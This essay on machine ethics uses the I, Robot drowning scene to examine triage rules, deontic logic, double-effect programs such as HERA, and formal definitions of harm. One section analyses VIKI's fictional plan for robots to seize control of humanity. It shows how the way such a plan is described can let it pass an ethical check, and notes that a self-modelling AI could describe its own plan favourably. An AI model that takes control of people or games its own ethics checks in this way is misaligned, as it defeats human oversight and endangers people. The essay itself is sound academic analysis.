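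The order of treatment under START roughly follows survival gain, not the chance of survival. The walking wounded have the best chances, but they wait because they will probably live without help. A robot that ranked people by chance of survival alone would treat them first. Suppose a man with a cut hand has a 99 per cent chance of living with or without treatment, and a woman with heavy bleeding has a 60 per cent chance with treatment and a 10 per cent chance without. Treatment would raise her chance by 50 percentage points and leave his unchanged. If the NS-4 compared only 45 with 11, it still chose the person with more to gain, because both people in the water would probably have died without help.

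START also sorts patients into broad categories instead of calculating percentages, and it does not rank patients within a category. Spooner and Sarah might well have ended up in the same category, since both were alive and in immediate danger. The responder would then have had to choose between them on other grounds, such as who was easier to free. Sarah's 11 per cent probably already includes that difficulty, because her injuries were minor and her main problem was that she could not get out. Responders also check patients again as conditions change, while the robot in the film decides once.

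Some of these rules do treat children differently. Under JumpSTART, a version of START for children, responders give five rescue breaths to a child who is not breathing but still has a pulse. An adult in that state would get none. A child's heart often keeps beating for a while after breathing stops, so rescue breaths are more likely to work. Children get the extra help for this medical reason, not because their lives count for more.

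New York State's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015), written for a severe influenza pandemic, come closer to the choice between Spooner and Sarah. They give the highest priority to patients who will probably recover with a ventilator and probably die without one, which again means ranking patients by survival gain. Doctors may favour a child over an adult only to break a tie between patients with similar prospects. Spooner's chance was four times Sarah's, so doctors following the guidelines would not have considered her age.

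## What a duty to save everyone requires when it cannot be met

A robot that saves Ann has allowed Ben to come to harm, so under the First Law it seems to do wrong whichever one it saves. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, shows which assumptions lead to this conclusion and what we would lose by giving up each one.

### Deriving the contradiction

Let *a* stand for "the robot saves Ann" and *b* for "the robot saves Ben". The other symbols are:

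- O for "the robot ought to make it true that", so O*a* means that the robot ought to save Ann
- C for "the robot can make it true that"
- ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", and ∨ for "or" (one or both)
- → for "if … then"

The argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* presents in much the same form, goes like this:

1. O*a* (the robot ought to save Ann)
2. O*b* (the robot ought to save Ben)
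3. ¬C(*a* ∧ *b*) (it cannot save both)
4. (O*a* ∧ O*b*) → O(*a* ∧ *b*) (separate duties combine into a joint duty)
5. O(*a* ∧ *b*) → C(*a* ∧ *b*) (ought implies can)
6. O(*a* ∧ *b*) (from 1, 2 and 4)
7. C(*a* ∧ *b*) (from 5 and 6)

Line 7 contradicts line 3. The first three lines only describe the riverbank and do not contradict each other. The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that a set of rules is consistent if, in some possible world, people can always obey all of them. The First Law passes that test, because there could be a world in which no two people are ever in danger at once. But passing the test does little to help a robot decide what to do when two people are in the water. To avoid the contradiction, one has to reject line 4, line 5, or the claim that both duties still hold in full when they conflict.

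### Ways out and what they cost

Bernard Williams and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen rejected line 4. On their view, the robot ought to save Ann and ought to save Ben, but it has no duty to save both. But we combine duties all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the example of someone who ought to visit Tom and ought, if he visits Tom, to give him a letter. Without a rule for combining duties, it no longer follows that he ought to give Tom the letter, and a robot's plans consist largely of steps like these.

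Van Fraassen considered a weaker rule that combines duties only when they are compatible. It led him to a paradox, which the logicians van der Torre and Tan later took up. On the riverbank it works as follows:

- The robot ought to save Ann. In standard deontic logic a duty carries over to whatever follows from it, so the robot ought to save Ann or paint the boathouse.
- The robot ought to save Ben. Saving Ben rules out saving Ann, so the robot ought not to save Ann.
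- These two conclusions are compatible, so they combine. The only way to satisfy both is to paint the boathouse, so the robot ought to paint the boathouse.

The same argument would work with any other irrelevant task. The second step is also a problem by itself, because it makes saving Ann both required and forbidden, which standard deontic logic rules out. That contradiction doesn't depend on line 4 or line 5, so rejecting one of them is not enough. Some newer systems, called adaptive logics, suspend the ordinary rules only for duties that actually conflict, so they would preserve the conclusion about Tom's letter.

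In 1962, E. J. Lemmon took dilemmas as counterexamples to line 5, the principle that ought implies can. On this view, the robot has a duty to save both people and fails in it whatever it does. This may capture how a person feels after having to leave someone behind, but it is a poor specification for a machine because it gives no guidance on what to do. A machine that had to obey it anyway might break down, as Asimov's Herbie does when every choice would harm someone.

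The remaining option is to treat the duties as defeasible, meaning that other considerations can override them. W. D. Ross made this idea famous in the 1930s. If a man has promised to meet a friend for lunch and his child starts choking, he still has a reason to keep the appointment, but all things considered, he ought to take the child to hospital. *Reason-based Deontic Logic* (Giordani, 2020) builds a system on this pattern, in which reasons can conflict but obligations cannot.

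Ann and Ben are a harder case than the lunch because both duties come from the same rule, and a rule cannot override itself. But we can still rank the robot's feasible outcomes by the duties they breach, counting one outcome as worse than another if it breaches all the same duties and at least one more. Staying on the bank breaches both duties, so it is worse than either rescue. Each rescue breaches only the duty to the person left behind, so neither is worse than the other. Let O mean "true in every feasible outcome that no other feasible outcome improves on". Both rescues make *a* ∨ *b* true, so O(*a* ∨ *b*) holds, and the robot ought to save Ann or Ben. But O*a* is false because one of the rescues leaves Ann in the water, and O*b* is false because the other leaves Ben there. This removes the contradiction but leaves the robot with no instruction about which person to save.

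This seems to match what most people think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that few would say a rescuer who can save only one of two drowning people does wrong whichever one she saves. It also constrains the robot, because it forbids the robot to do nothing.

Programmers have used such rankings. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, described software for an uncrewed aircraft making an emergency landing. The software chooses the plan that breaks the fewest and least serious rules. Harming people is the worst breach, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. They checked every combination of available landing sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on an empty road only if there was no empty field. If the only options were two fields with one person in each, the ranking would produce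 a tie, as it does on the riverbank.

Some philosophers accept that an agent with two duties who can fulfil only one must do one or the other, but they don't accept this when every option is forbidden. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard makes a mother decide which of her two children will be killed, and tells her that both will die if she refuses. It sounds wrong to say that she has a duty to pick one, because by picking she takes part in a killing. A robot on the riverbank with two people to rescue and time for only one hands nobody over to be killed, so its position differs from hers, even though every option breaches the First Law.

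### Regret and explanation

Williams and Marcus thought that the feelings of a person forced to choose are evidence that the unmet duty still holds. If a rescuer can save only one of two people, they argued, she will rightly feel guilty about the one she doesn't save. Guilt is appropriate only if she has done something wrong, so she must have done wrong whichever person she saved.

The usual reply is that this argument assumes what it is meant to prove. Everyone agrees that the rescuer should feel bad, but the feeling might be regret, which one can have without believing one has done wrong. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will deeply regret the pain and still be sure that she was right to operate. To insist that the rescuer should feel guilt and not just regret, one must already think that she has failed in a duty.

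People also feel guilt they do not deserve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a careful driver who kills a seven-year-old boy when the boy's sled slides under his car. The driver could not have seen the boy coming, yet we would think less of him if he said he had nothing to feel guilty about and owed the parents no apology. Spooner's nightmares are similar. He survived and Sarah did not, although he did nothing wrong in the water and tried to give up his place.

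A rescuer can owe something to the person left behind without having wronged them. Ross thought that someone who breaks a trivial promise in order to help a person in need should still make it up to the person he promised. A coach who rightly picks one player for the team should still talk to the one she left out. By the same reasoning, Sarah's family could ask for an explanation even if the robot chose correctly.

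A robot might not be able to feel regret, but it can keep a record of what it did and why. *Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots* (Scheutz, Malle and Briggs, 2015) presents an early system that does this. When every available action would violate some norm, the robot consults an ethical reasoner and records what it then does, so that it can justify its choice to anyone who blames it. The NS-4's record would have to include more than the two percentages, because Sarah's parents would want to know whether the robot could have come back for her and whether it took Spooner's order into account.

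### The doctrine of double effect

The duty to save Ann or Ben does not limit what the robot may do to the person it leaves behind. The robot may have to leave Ben in the water to save Ann, but that does not mean it may take his life jacket and give it to her. Under the doctrine of double effect, which has its roots in Catholic theology, these cases differ because a harm may be permissible as a side effect of a good act but not as its means.

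Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, wrote the doctrine as five conditions that a program can check. An action passes if:

1. the action itself is good or neutral
2. the agent intends no bad consequence
3. the agent intends at least one good consequence
4. no bad consequence is a means to a good one
5. the good that the action causes outweighs the bad

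HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", is a software library that can apply several moral theories to the same situation. The programmer describes the situation as a causal model, which lists the possible actions and consequences and what the agent intends. For each consequence, the model also includes an equation showing what it depends on and a number for how good or bad it is. The program counts one thing as a cause of another if both are true in the model and switching off the first makes the second false.

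Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, used a logic with operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do. Their conditions are similar, but the net benefit has to exceed a set threshold. They also use a different test for whether a harm is a means to some good. The program deletes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the harm, then checks whether the good still comes about.

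They tried this on two versions of the trolley problem, with two people on the main track. In one version, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person. If the program deletes that person, the switch still saves the two, so the death is a side effect and the action passes. In the other version, the agent can push the third person in front of the trolley to stop it. If the program deletes that person, the two die, so the death is a means. Each death counts as −1, so both actions have a net benefit of 1, above the threshold of 0.5. Pushing fails only because it uses a harm as a means.

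Their program needs access to the agent's intentions, which behaviour alone does not reveal. Two self-driving cars might each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. If one of them has learned to like killing dogs, only the other complies with the doctrine. The program also could not handle uncertainty, so it could not have used the 45 and 11 per cent figures in the drowning case. *Strength Factors* (2017) set out an uncertainty system for the same kind of logic, and *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) sketched an algorithm to help automate its proofs.

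### Leaving Sarah

The drowning case fits easily into HERA. To keep the model simple, suppose at first that whoever the robot reaches will live. The two equations, in which := means "is true exactly when", are:

*Sarah drowns* := ¬(*robot goes to Sarah*)

*Spooner drowns* := ¬(*robot goes to Spooner*)

Each drowning counts as −1 and each survival as +1. Going to Spooner is neutral in itself, and the robot intends only that he should live, which is good. Sarah's drowning is not a means to his survival, because he would still live if the program set her drowning to false. Nor is it a consequence of his rescue, because she would also have drowned if the robot had stayed out of the water. Spooner's survival is therefore the only effect of the action that has a value, and the action passes all five conditions. Putting the chances back in, with +45 for his rescue, does not change the result.

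Going to Sarah also passes for the same reasons, so the doctrine does not choose between them. It also does not forbid the robot to let both drown, because Lindner and colleagues gave inaction no direct consequences for the test to evaluate. That is a serious gap in a rule for a rescue robot. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 systems, that a decision not to act also has a moral dimension.

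Another of HERA's principles, based on the work of the economist Vilfredo Pareto, can fill this gap. It rules out an option if another is better in at least one respect and worse in none. By this test, either rescue is better than staying on the bank, and neither is better than the other, so the robot must save one of the two people. Together, the two principles give a workable rule that the robot must save somebody but must not harm anybody else to do so.

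### VIKI's plan

VIKI wants its robots to control people because people fight wars and damage the planet, and it accepts that some people will die. Like the robots that devised the Zeroth Law, it puts humanity ahead of individual people. If, for illustration, the model counts the deaths as −1,000 and humanity's safety as +1,000,000, the weighing condition is met, and VIKI could always meet it by choosing a larger number for humanity. If VIKI intends only humanity's safety, and the order to take over is neutral in itself, the verdict depends on whether the deaths are a means to that safety.

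In one model, the takeover separately causes the deaths and humanity's safety. If the program removes the deaths from the model, the robots are still in control and humanity is still safe, so the deaths are a side effect and the plan passes.

In another model, humanity is safe only if the robots take control and people stop resisting, which they do because the robots have killed those who fought back. If the program removes the deaths from the model, the resistance continues and humanity is not safe. Here the deaths are a means to humanity's safety, so the plan is impermissible however large the benefit.

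Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test gives a different result for the second model. Their program would delete the resisters themselves. Nobody would then resist and the takeover would succeed, so the program would classify the deaths as a side effect. The two tests agree again if the robots kill some people to frighten the rest, because that plan cannot work without victims.

| How people die in VIKI's plan | HERA's test | Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test |
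|---|---|---|
| In the confusion of the takeover | Side effect | Side effect |
| Because they stand in the way | Means | Side effect |
| As a warning to others | Means | Means |

The film supports more than one row. The robots announce that they are trying to avoid human losses, which suggests that any losses are side effects. But they also try to kill Spooner in a road tunnel because his investigation threatens the plan. In both programs, killing him would still break the rule against intending harm, provided that VIKI lists its intentions honestly.

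Neither program checks whether VIKI could have protected humanity in a less deadly way. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord included a condition that a harmful act must be unavoidable, but left it out of the formal version because it requires difficult reasoning about what could have happened instead.

### How much depends on the description

The obvious objection is that the programmer decides the verdict by choosing how to describe the act. The drowning case shows how little it takes. Suppose the programmer had copied HERA's trolley model, in which throwing the switch causes a death, and had written:

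*Sarah drowns* := *robot goes to Spooner*

This also fits what happens in the film, but it implies that she would have lived if the robot had not gone to him. Her death now counts as a consequence of his rescue, so the total is +1 − 1 = 0, and the action fails because the good does not outweigh the bad. If the programmer uses the survival chances instead, going to Spooner scores 45 − 11 = 34 and passes, while the corresponding model for going to Sarah scores 11 − 45 = −34 and fails. The test previously permitted either rescue, but it now compares survival chances, as the NS-4 did.

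Dennis and Fisher ran into the problem in practice. They described a smart home, running a new version of HERA's double-effect test, that would not evacuate people during a fire at night. The programmers had given the lights a value of −1 because they use electricity, and people needed the lights to see their way out. The test forbids using a bad consequence as a means to a good one, however trivial the harm, so it ruled out the evacuation even though getting everyone to safety was worth +10.

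They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on, so the lights themselves are neutral and the house can evacuate. Unfortunately, the same change would help VIKI. If the loss of people's freedom is bad and is also what keeps them safe, VIKI's plan fails even if nobody dies. But a programmer could remove this objection by making the robots' control neutral and listing the loss of freedom as a further consequence of it.

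Philosophers faced this problem long before programmers did. In the 1967 article that introduced the trolley problem, Philippa Foot discussed a man stuck in the mouth of a cave, whose companions will drown unless they blow him up with dynamite. She thought it absurd for them to claim that they did not want to kill him, only to blow him to pieces. Writing down a causal model at least makes such a claim explicit, so that other people can object to it.

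One reply to the objection is to test the finished system on cases where people agree on the answer. Dennis and Fisher checked whether their house would evacuate in a fire regardless of the time of day and other background facts. This works well for house fires, and it can also catch a bad description of a takeover if somebody has thought to include one in the tests. But in such cases people's prior judgment decides what is right, and the programmers adjust the model until the doctrine gives the same answer.

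Another reply is to have the test cover people as well as events. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) added such a test to HERA, based on Kant's rule that one must never treat a person merely as a means. The program can check whether an action treats a particular person as a means and whether it also treats that person as an end. For VIKI, the test would check whether the plan serves the people it kills, and serving "humanity" would not be enough. The programmer still has to specify whom each action affects.

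Finally, the robot could build the model itself. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) criticised HERA because a human has to supply the causal model in advance and the robot cannot revise it in a new situation. Lindner and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and hoped that robots would learn such models from observation or conversation. They had already let a robot hold several models, each with its own probability, so that it could estimate how likely an action was to be permissible. So far this covered only uncertainty about what is good or bad, not about causes or intentions. A robot that learned its own models would no longer depend on a programmer's description, but VIKI would then also supply the description of its own plan.

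## What counts as harm

Asimov's later robots follow an instruction to take the least harmful course, but the instruction is incomplete until someone defines harm. Sarah's drowning is clearly bad for her. It is less clear whether the robot harmed her by saving Spooner instead. Harm involves a comparison, and someone has to decide what to compare her drowning with. That decision can change whom the robot should save.

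### Worse off than what?

Philosophers most often start from the counterfactual comparative account of harm, on which an action harms someone if she ends up worse off than she would otherwise have been, and benefits her if she ends up better off. The situation used for comparison is called the default. It is often the one in which the agent does nothing, but if a surgeon botches an operation, people compare the result with what a competent surgeon would have achieved.

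The philosopher Ben Bradley objected to this account with a story in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so Batman seems to have harmed him, but most people would say that Batman only failed to benefit him. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, replied that if the giver has no obligation to hand over the clubs, the default is that the giver keeps them. If a customer has already paid a shop clerk for the clubs, the default is that the customer gets them, and the clerk harms the customer by keeping them. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, made the same point about tips. An American diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter, who could expect one, but a diner in a country without that custom does not.

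So the default already contains a judgment about what people can expect from each other. A robot cannot make that judgment just by measuring how well off people are.

Richens and colleagues also imagined a bystander who has no duty of care and leaves a dying patient untreated. The default is no treatment, so he fails to benefit the patient. If a doctor who is supposed to treat the patient does the same, the default is treatment, and she harms the patient. Asimov's inaction clause puts a robot in the doctor's position towards every human being, so failing to help people is no longer distinct from harming them. Richens and colleagues found the Zeroth Law ambiguous on this point, because allowing humanity to come to harm could mean either harming it or failing to benefit it.

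### The drowning case with different defaults

Suppose harm is measured against what would have happened if no robot had been present. Spooner and Sarah would then both have drowned. Rescuing either one makes that person better off and leaves the other no worse off, so neither rescue harms anyone. Staying out of the water harms no one either. A robot that only minimises harm therefore has no reason to prefer either person, or to rescue anyone.

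Now suppose the default is the best the robot could have done for each person. If the robot saves Spooner, Sarah loses her 0.11 chance of living, and if it saves Sarah, Spooner loses his 0.45 chance. The robot therefore saves Spooner. With this default, the total harm of any action is 0.56 minus the expected number of survivors, so the action that minimises harm is always the one that maximises expected survivors, and counting Sarah's lost chance as a harm doesn't change the NS-4's choice.

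Another possible default is that the robot obeys Spooner and goes to Sarah. Leaving her then takes away her 0.11 chance of survival, while going to her harms nobody, because Spooner would not have been rescued under that default.

| Default | Harm if the robot goes to Spooner | Harm if it goes to Sarah | Harm if it rescues nobody | Least harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robot was present | 0 | 0 | 0 | All equal |
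| The best for each person | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.56 | Going to Spooner |
| The robot obeys Spooner | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | Going to Sarah |

Measuring harm against the best possible outcome for each person gets the robot into the water without orders, but it gives a terrible answer in a hospital. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern discussed a version of Grau's organ case, in which killing a healthy man called Billy would save five patients. They took as the default that everyone continues in their current state of health, so taking Billy's organs harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody. This works only if, for the patients, continuing means dying of their illness. If the default is instead the best that the hospital could do for each person, leaving Billy alone harms five people and taking his organs harms one, so a robot that minimises harm would kill him.

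If a robot should save someone from the river and also leave Billy alone, it therefore needs either different defaults for the two cases or a further rule. The ban on using a harm as a means would be enough, and Asimov's ranking of active harm above passive harm might be too.

### Comparing two outcomes for the same person

Richens and colleagues wanted a definition of harm that a machine could calculate. They used a causal model, as HERA does, with equations that include background facts such as a patient's genes. Changing the action in the equations while keeping the background facts the same shows what would have happened to the same patient.

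Suppose the agent takes action *a* and outcome *y* follows. Leaving out the circumstances to keep the formula short, the harm compared with a default action is:

harm(*a*, *y*) = Σ P(*y*\* | *a*, *y*) × max(0, *U*(*y*\*) − *U*(*y*))

The sum runs over every outcome *y*\* that the default action might have produced. P(*y*\* | *a*, *y*) is the probability that it would have produced *y*\*, given what actually happened, and *U* is the person's utility, meaning how good an outcome is for them. Taking the maximum with zero drops the cases where the default would have been no better, so a benefit in one case cannot cancel a harm in another. The formula for benefit swaps the two utilities. Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the action's expected utility minus the default's.

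Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the other 40 per cent, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. The survival rates are equal, but they reported that doctors systematically favour Treatment 1.

If the default is no treatment, Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0, because nobody who dies after it would have lived without it, and an expected benefit of 0.3. Treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered by themselves. If an allergy to the treatment is independent of the ability to recover, these patients make up 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 of all patients. The expected benefit of Treatment 2 is 0.4, so its net benefit is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, the same as for Treatment 1. A robot that maximised expected survivors would have no preference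 between the treatments.

Richens and colleagues made an agent averse to harm by subtracting λ times the expected harm from the expected utility, where λ is the strength of the aversion. A positive λ fits Shiffrin's argument in *Harm and Its Moral Significance* (2012) that avoiding harm seems to matter more than providing comparable benefits, and often more than providing greater ones.

This penalty can also make the robot save Sarah. If the default is to obey Spooner and we add the scores for both people, going to Spooner scores 0.45 − 0.11λ and going to Sarah scores 0.11, so the robot goes to Sarah if λ is more than about 3.1. At that threshold, harms count 1 + λ, or about 4.1, times as much as benefits. Sarah's survival needed the same weight when the argument for saving her was that she is a child. Here the weight comes from the default, so it would be the same if she were 40.

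### The theorem about maximising expected utility

Richens and colleagues then proved that agents that maximise expected utility cannot be relied on to avoid needless harm. They called an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. For almost any utility function, the way actions lead to outcomes can change so that a strictly harmful action maximises expected utility. Retraining the agent under the new conditions does not help. The theorem applies whenever outcomes matter to some extent, so it does not cover, for example, a patient who would always rather die treated than live untreated.

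The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because it shows only that an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent to harm, not that it would give up any utility to cause it. Such an agent has already picked an action with the highest expected utility, so a less harmful alternative can at best tie with it, as Treatment 1 ties with Treatment 2. The theorem also does not show how often such ties occur, since one is enough for the proof.

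A second theorem is not limited to ties. It covers any objective that depends only on the action, the circumstances and the actual outcome, including one learned from human feedback. Richens and colleagues also proved that subtracting a penalty for harm prevents strictly harmful choices in every environment if the agent has the right causal model.

Near-ties may matter more in practice. Richens and colleagues applied their method to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole based on trial data, with a dose of zero as the default. A doctor who chose a dose somewhat below the one with the largest average effect could reduce expected harm by 90 per cent and lose only 2 per cent of the effect.

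### Causing someone to fall below a default

Beckers and colleagues defined harm through causation. They also used a default utility, which is a level of well-being, where Richens and colleagues used a default action. On Beckers and colleagues' definition, an action harms a person if:

1. the person's utility is below the default utility
2. for some alternative action, the agent's taking the actual action rather than the alternative caused the actual outcome rather than a better one

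They objected to using default actions because an agent who performs the default action can never count as harming anyone. A doctor might follow the guidelines and give a patient a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, she has not harmed him. Richens and colleagues replied that no action is harmful compared with itself, and that someone who wants to know what the drug did should use giving no treatment as the default.

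Beckers and colleagues measured harm by subtracting the utility of the actual outcome from the default utility or the utility of the better outcome, whichever is lower. If several alternatives would have been better, the largest difference counts. Suppose Alice should tip a waiter $20 but has only $5 with her. If she gives him $5, she does not harm him, because she could not have given more. If she gives him $1, the harm is the other $4 she could have given.

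If the default is being cured, Treatment 2 harms the 20 per cent of patients it kills. Treatment 1 now harms 16 per cent, because four-fifths of the 20 per cent who die after it would have lived with Treatment 2. Treatment 1 is still less harmful, but by a smaller margin.

The two groups disagree about which numbers are right. Beckers and colleagues pointed out that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so refusing to treat would be better than Treatment 2. The same problem arises with the robot that has no reason to enter the water. This is a serious objection to minimising harm alone, but less serious for an agent that also counts utility. Refusing treatment scores 0.5 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so that agent would refuse only if λ were above 3.

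Richens and colleagues thought it odd to say that Treatment 1 harms patients who would also have died without it. People would normally say the treatment was less effective for those patients. But the researchers accepted that comparing a treatment with the best available one may suit a doctor who can tell in advance which treatment will work.

### When the person would have been harmed anyway

Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. He would have died anyway, so on the simple counterfactual account the heart attack did not harm him. Philosophers call such cases pre-emption. The same problem arises for a rescue robot if Ben, on the riverbank, is sure to drown within minutes. If the robot takes his life jacket for Ann and he drowns at once, he is no worse off than he would have been, so on the simple account the robot has not harmed him. By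 the same reasoning, a robot could kill anyone who was about to die without harming them.

Beckers and colleagues avoided this by using a definition of causation developed by Halpern. The test is whether the outcome would have been different without the action, but some of the other facts can be held as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If that fact is held fixed and the heart attack is removed, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. By the same reasoning, the robot harmed Ben. In their own example with a machine, a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, and it harms the refugees even though rebels were about to kill everyone in the camp.

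Richens and colleagues solved the problem by choosing which of an action's effects to count. In their version, Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have robbed him. If one counts only the direct effect of Alice's theft and ignores that it stopped Eve's, Alice harmed Bob. But suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death and Alice, who is too far away to free him, shoots him to spare him the pain. Alice's purpose is to prevent Eve's torture, and one has to count that effect to conclude that Alice did not harm Bob overall.

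Beckers and colleagues complained that this gives the person building the model too much freedom, but their own definition also leaves some. In their example, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured him more badly. They called a harm strict only if the alternative would not have been worse, so the manufacturer can deny strict harm by listing only two options, hitting the fence and hitting the stationary car. The harm becomes strict if the list also includes warning the driver and he could then have found a safe way out.

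Richens and colleagues tested Beckers and colleagues' definition with the case of a drowning soldier whose officer could swim out to save him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the soldier is shot. He would have died either way. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire and suppose that the officer swam out, the soldier lives. Under the definition, the officer therefore harmed him by not attempting the rescue.

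The definition gives a similar result for a person who cares about both Ann and Ben. In an appendix, Beckers and colleagues discussed a choice like Sophie's between two children. The default is that both live. If she chooses the first child, one can hold that child's survival fixed while changing her choice to the second, and then both live. So her choice harms her whichever child she picks, although no choice would have saved both. Under the definition, as under the First Law, every option involves a harm, and neither gives a reason to prefer one option.

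Keeping facts fixed helps in the case of Ben's life jacket but misleads in the officer's. Philosophers have proposed other repairs. Immerman defended a revised counterfactual account in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, and *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* gives priority to the alternatives relevant to a particular question about someone's interests. Bradley thought that no repair would work, called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved notions. In *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, Carlson argued that the account cannot explain why harm matters morally or to a person's own interests. The debate continues, and Adam Wingårdh, whose paper features in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), thinks that objections based on special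 cases have limited force.

### Five million headaches and one death

A robot that chooses between people also has to combine harms to different people. The obvious method is to add them, but then enough small harms outweigh any large one. If a headache counts as a millionth of a death, a million headaches are as bad as a death. The philosopher Alastair Norcross claimed that most people reject this however many headaches there are, and that their other judgments do not fit together either. He compared three events:

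- one person dies prematurely
- five million people have moderate headaches
- five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying

He claimed that most people make three judgments that form a circle. They think the death is worse than the headaches, and the headaches are worse than the risk if it comes from driving to buy painkillers. But they think the risk is worse than the death if it comes from poisonous gas in a city, which is understandable, since about five people would die.

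Beckers and colleagues answered that people weigh the same probability differently in the two stories. Driving is familiar, so people treat its risk as practically zero, while the gas is new and frightening, so they exaggerate its risk. The two risks therefore count as different harms, which removes the circularity.

Such weighting may describe how people judge, but it is a doubtful guide for a robot. Beckers and colleagues themselves cited the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's finding that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which led to more deaths. In the drowning case, weighting would make no difference as long as higher probabilities get higher weights, because Spooner would still lose more than Sarah.

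Distorted probabilities also do not explain why a death should be worse than any number of headaches, since both are certain. To account for this, Beckers and colleagues suggested a penalty for policies that concentrate harm on an identifiable group, which can be a single person. The penalty adds a fixed amount to a policy's total harm if the group's average harm exceeds everyone's average by more than a set margin.

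A large enough penalty makes the death worse than five million headaches, but some larger number of headaches would still be worse. If the penalty equals ten deaths and a headache is still a millionth of a death, eleven million headaches are as bad as one death with the penalty. The penalty also would not make the robot save Sarah. Each rescue places all the harm on one person, and leaving Spooner harms him more than leaving Sarah harms her, so his loss exceeds the margin for the penalty whenever hers does. Beckers and colleagues noted that when every option harms some group by more than the margin, the choice again depends on adding up the harms.

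### Harms that no trial can measure

Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment. Richens and colleagues give an example with two treatments. In a trial of either one, 20 per cent of treated patients and 50 per cent of untreated patients would die. From these figures alone, the share of treated patients who died because of the treatment and would have lived without it could be anything from 0 to 20 per cent. Richens and colleagues got 0 for one treatment and 10 per cent for the other because they specified how each one works.

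Some statisticians therefore prefer a definition that uses only what experiments can show. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to “Perspectives on ‘harm’ in personalized medicine”*, contrasted counterfactual harm with interventionist harm, which exists when a treatment has a lower average utility than the alternative. Interventionist harm is easier to measure, but it cannot distinguish Treatment 1 from Treatment 2.

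Sawant and Stensrud (2025) raised a different objection in *Counterfactual Harm*, using a hypothetical tuberculosis case with six outcomes, from death (1) to a full cure without side effects (6). Without treatment, a sixth of patients die and the rest keep a latent infection (4). Strong antibiotics cure half with side effects (5) and leave the other half with a highly resistant infection (2). Weak antibiotics fully cure a sixth and leave the rest with a less resistant infection (3).

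At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with none, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who changes treatment whenever at least as many patients gain as lose would go from none to strong to weak, and then back to none. If each outcome's number is used as its utility, all three options have an average utility of 3.5. Comparing average utilities cannot produce a circle like the doctor's, but Sawant and Stensrud acknowledged that other reasonable numbers for the outcomes could rank the treatments in any order.

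The circle arises because the doctor counts how many patients end up worse off, but not by how much, and resets the default after each change. Richens and colleagues' penalty measures the size of each loss. With one fixed default, it gives every option a single score, so the ranking cannot form a circle. This kind of circle also doesn't arise when the only outcomes are living and dying, as in the drowning case.

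Researchers still build on counterfactual harm despite these problems. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm that an AI system expects from a decision relative to a default decision, and shows that an observer can estimate it approximately from the system's behaviour. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the share of people who do worse under an action that is better on average. In the drowning case, going to Spooner is better on average, but in 11 of every hundred such crashes a girl whom the robot could have saved would die as a result.

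## Choosing before the facts are known

When the NS-4 leaves Sarah behind, it cannot know whether this is one of the 11 crashes in a hundred in which it would have saved her. It has only a probability, and a real robot might not have even that. What it should do depends partly on which of three positions it is in:

- It knows the probabilities, as a gambler knows the odds on a fair die. Decision theorists call this choosing under risk, and the film treats its 45 and 11 per cent this way.
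- It has probabilities but cannot rely on them, perhaps because they come from a handful of earlier crashes or from crashes of another kind.
- It knows what might happen but has no idea how likely any of it is. This is choosing under ignorance.

### Three rules that can disagree

The usual rule for choosing under risk is to maximise expected value. This means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results for each action and choosing the action with the highest total. If the value of an outcome is simply the number of people who survive, the total is the expected number of survivors.

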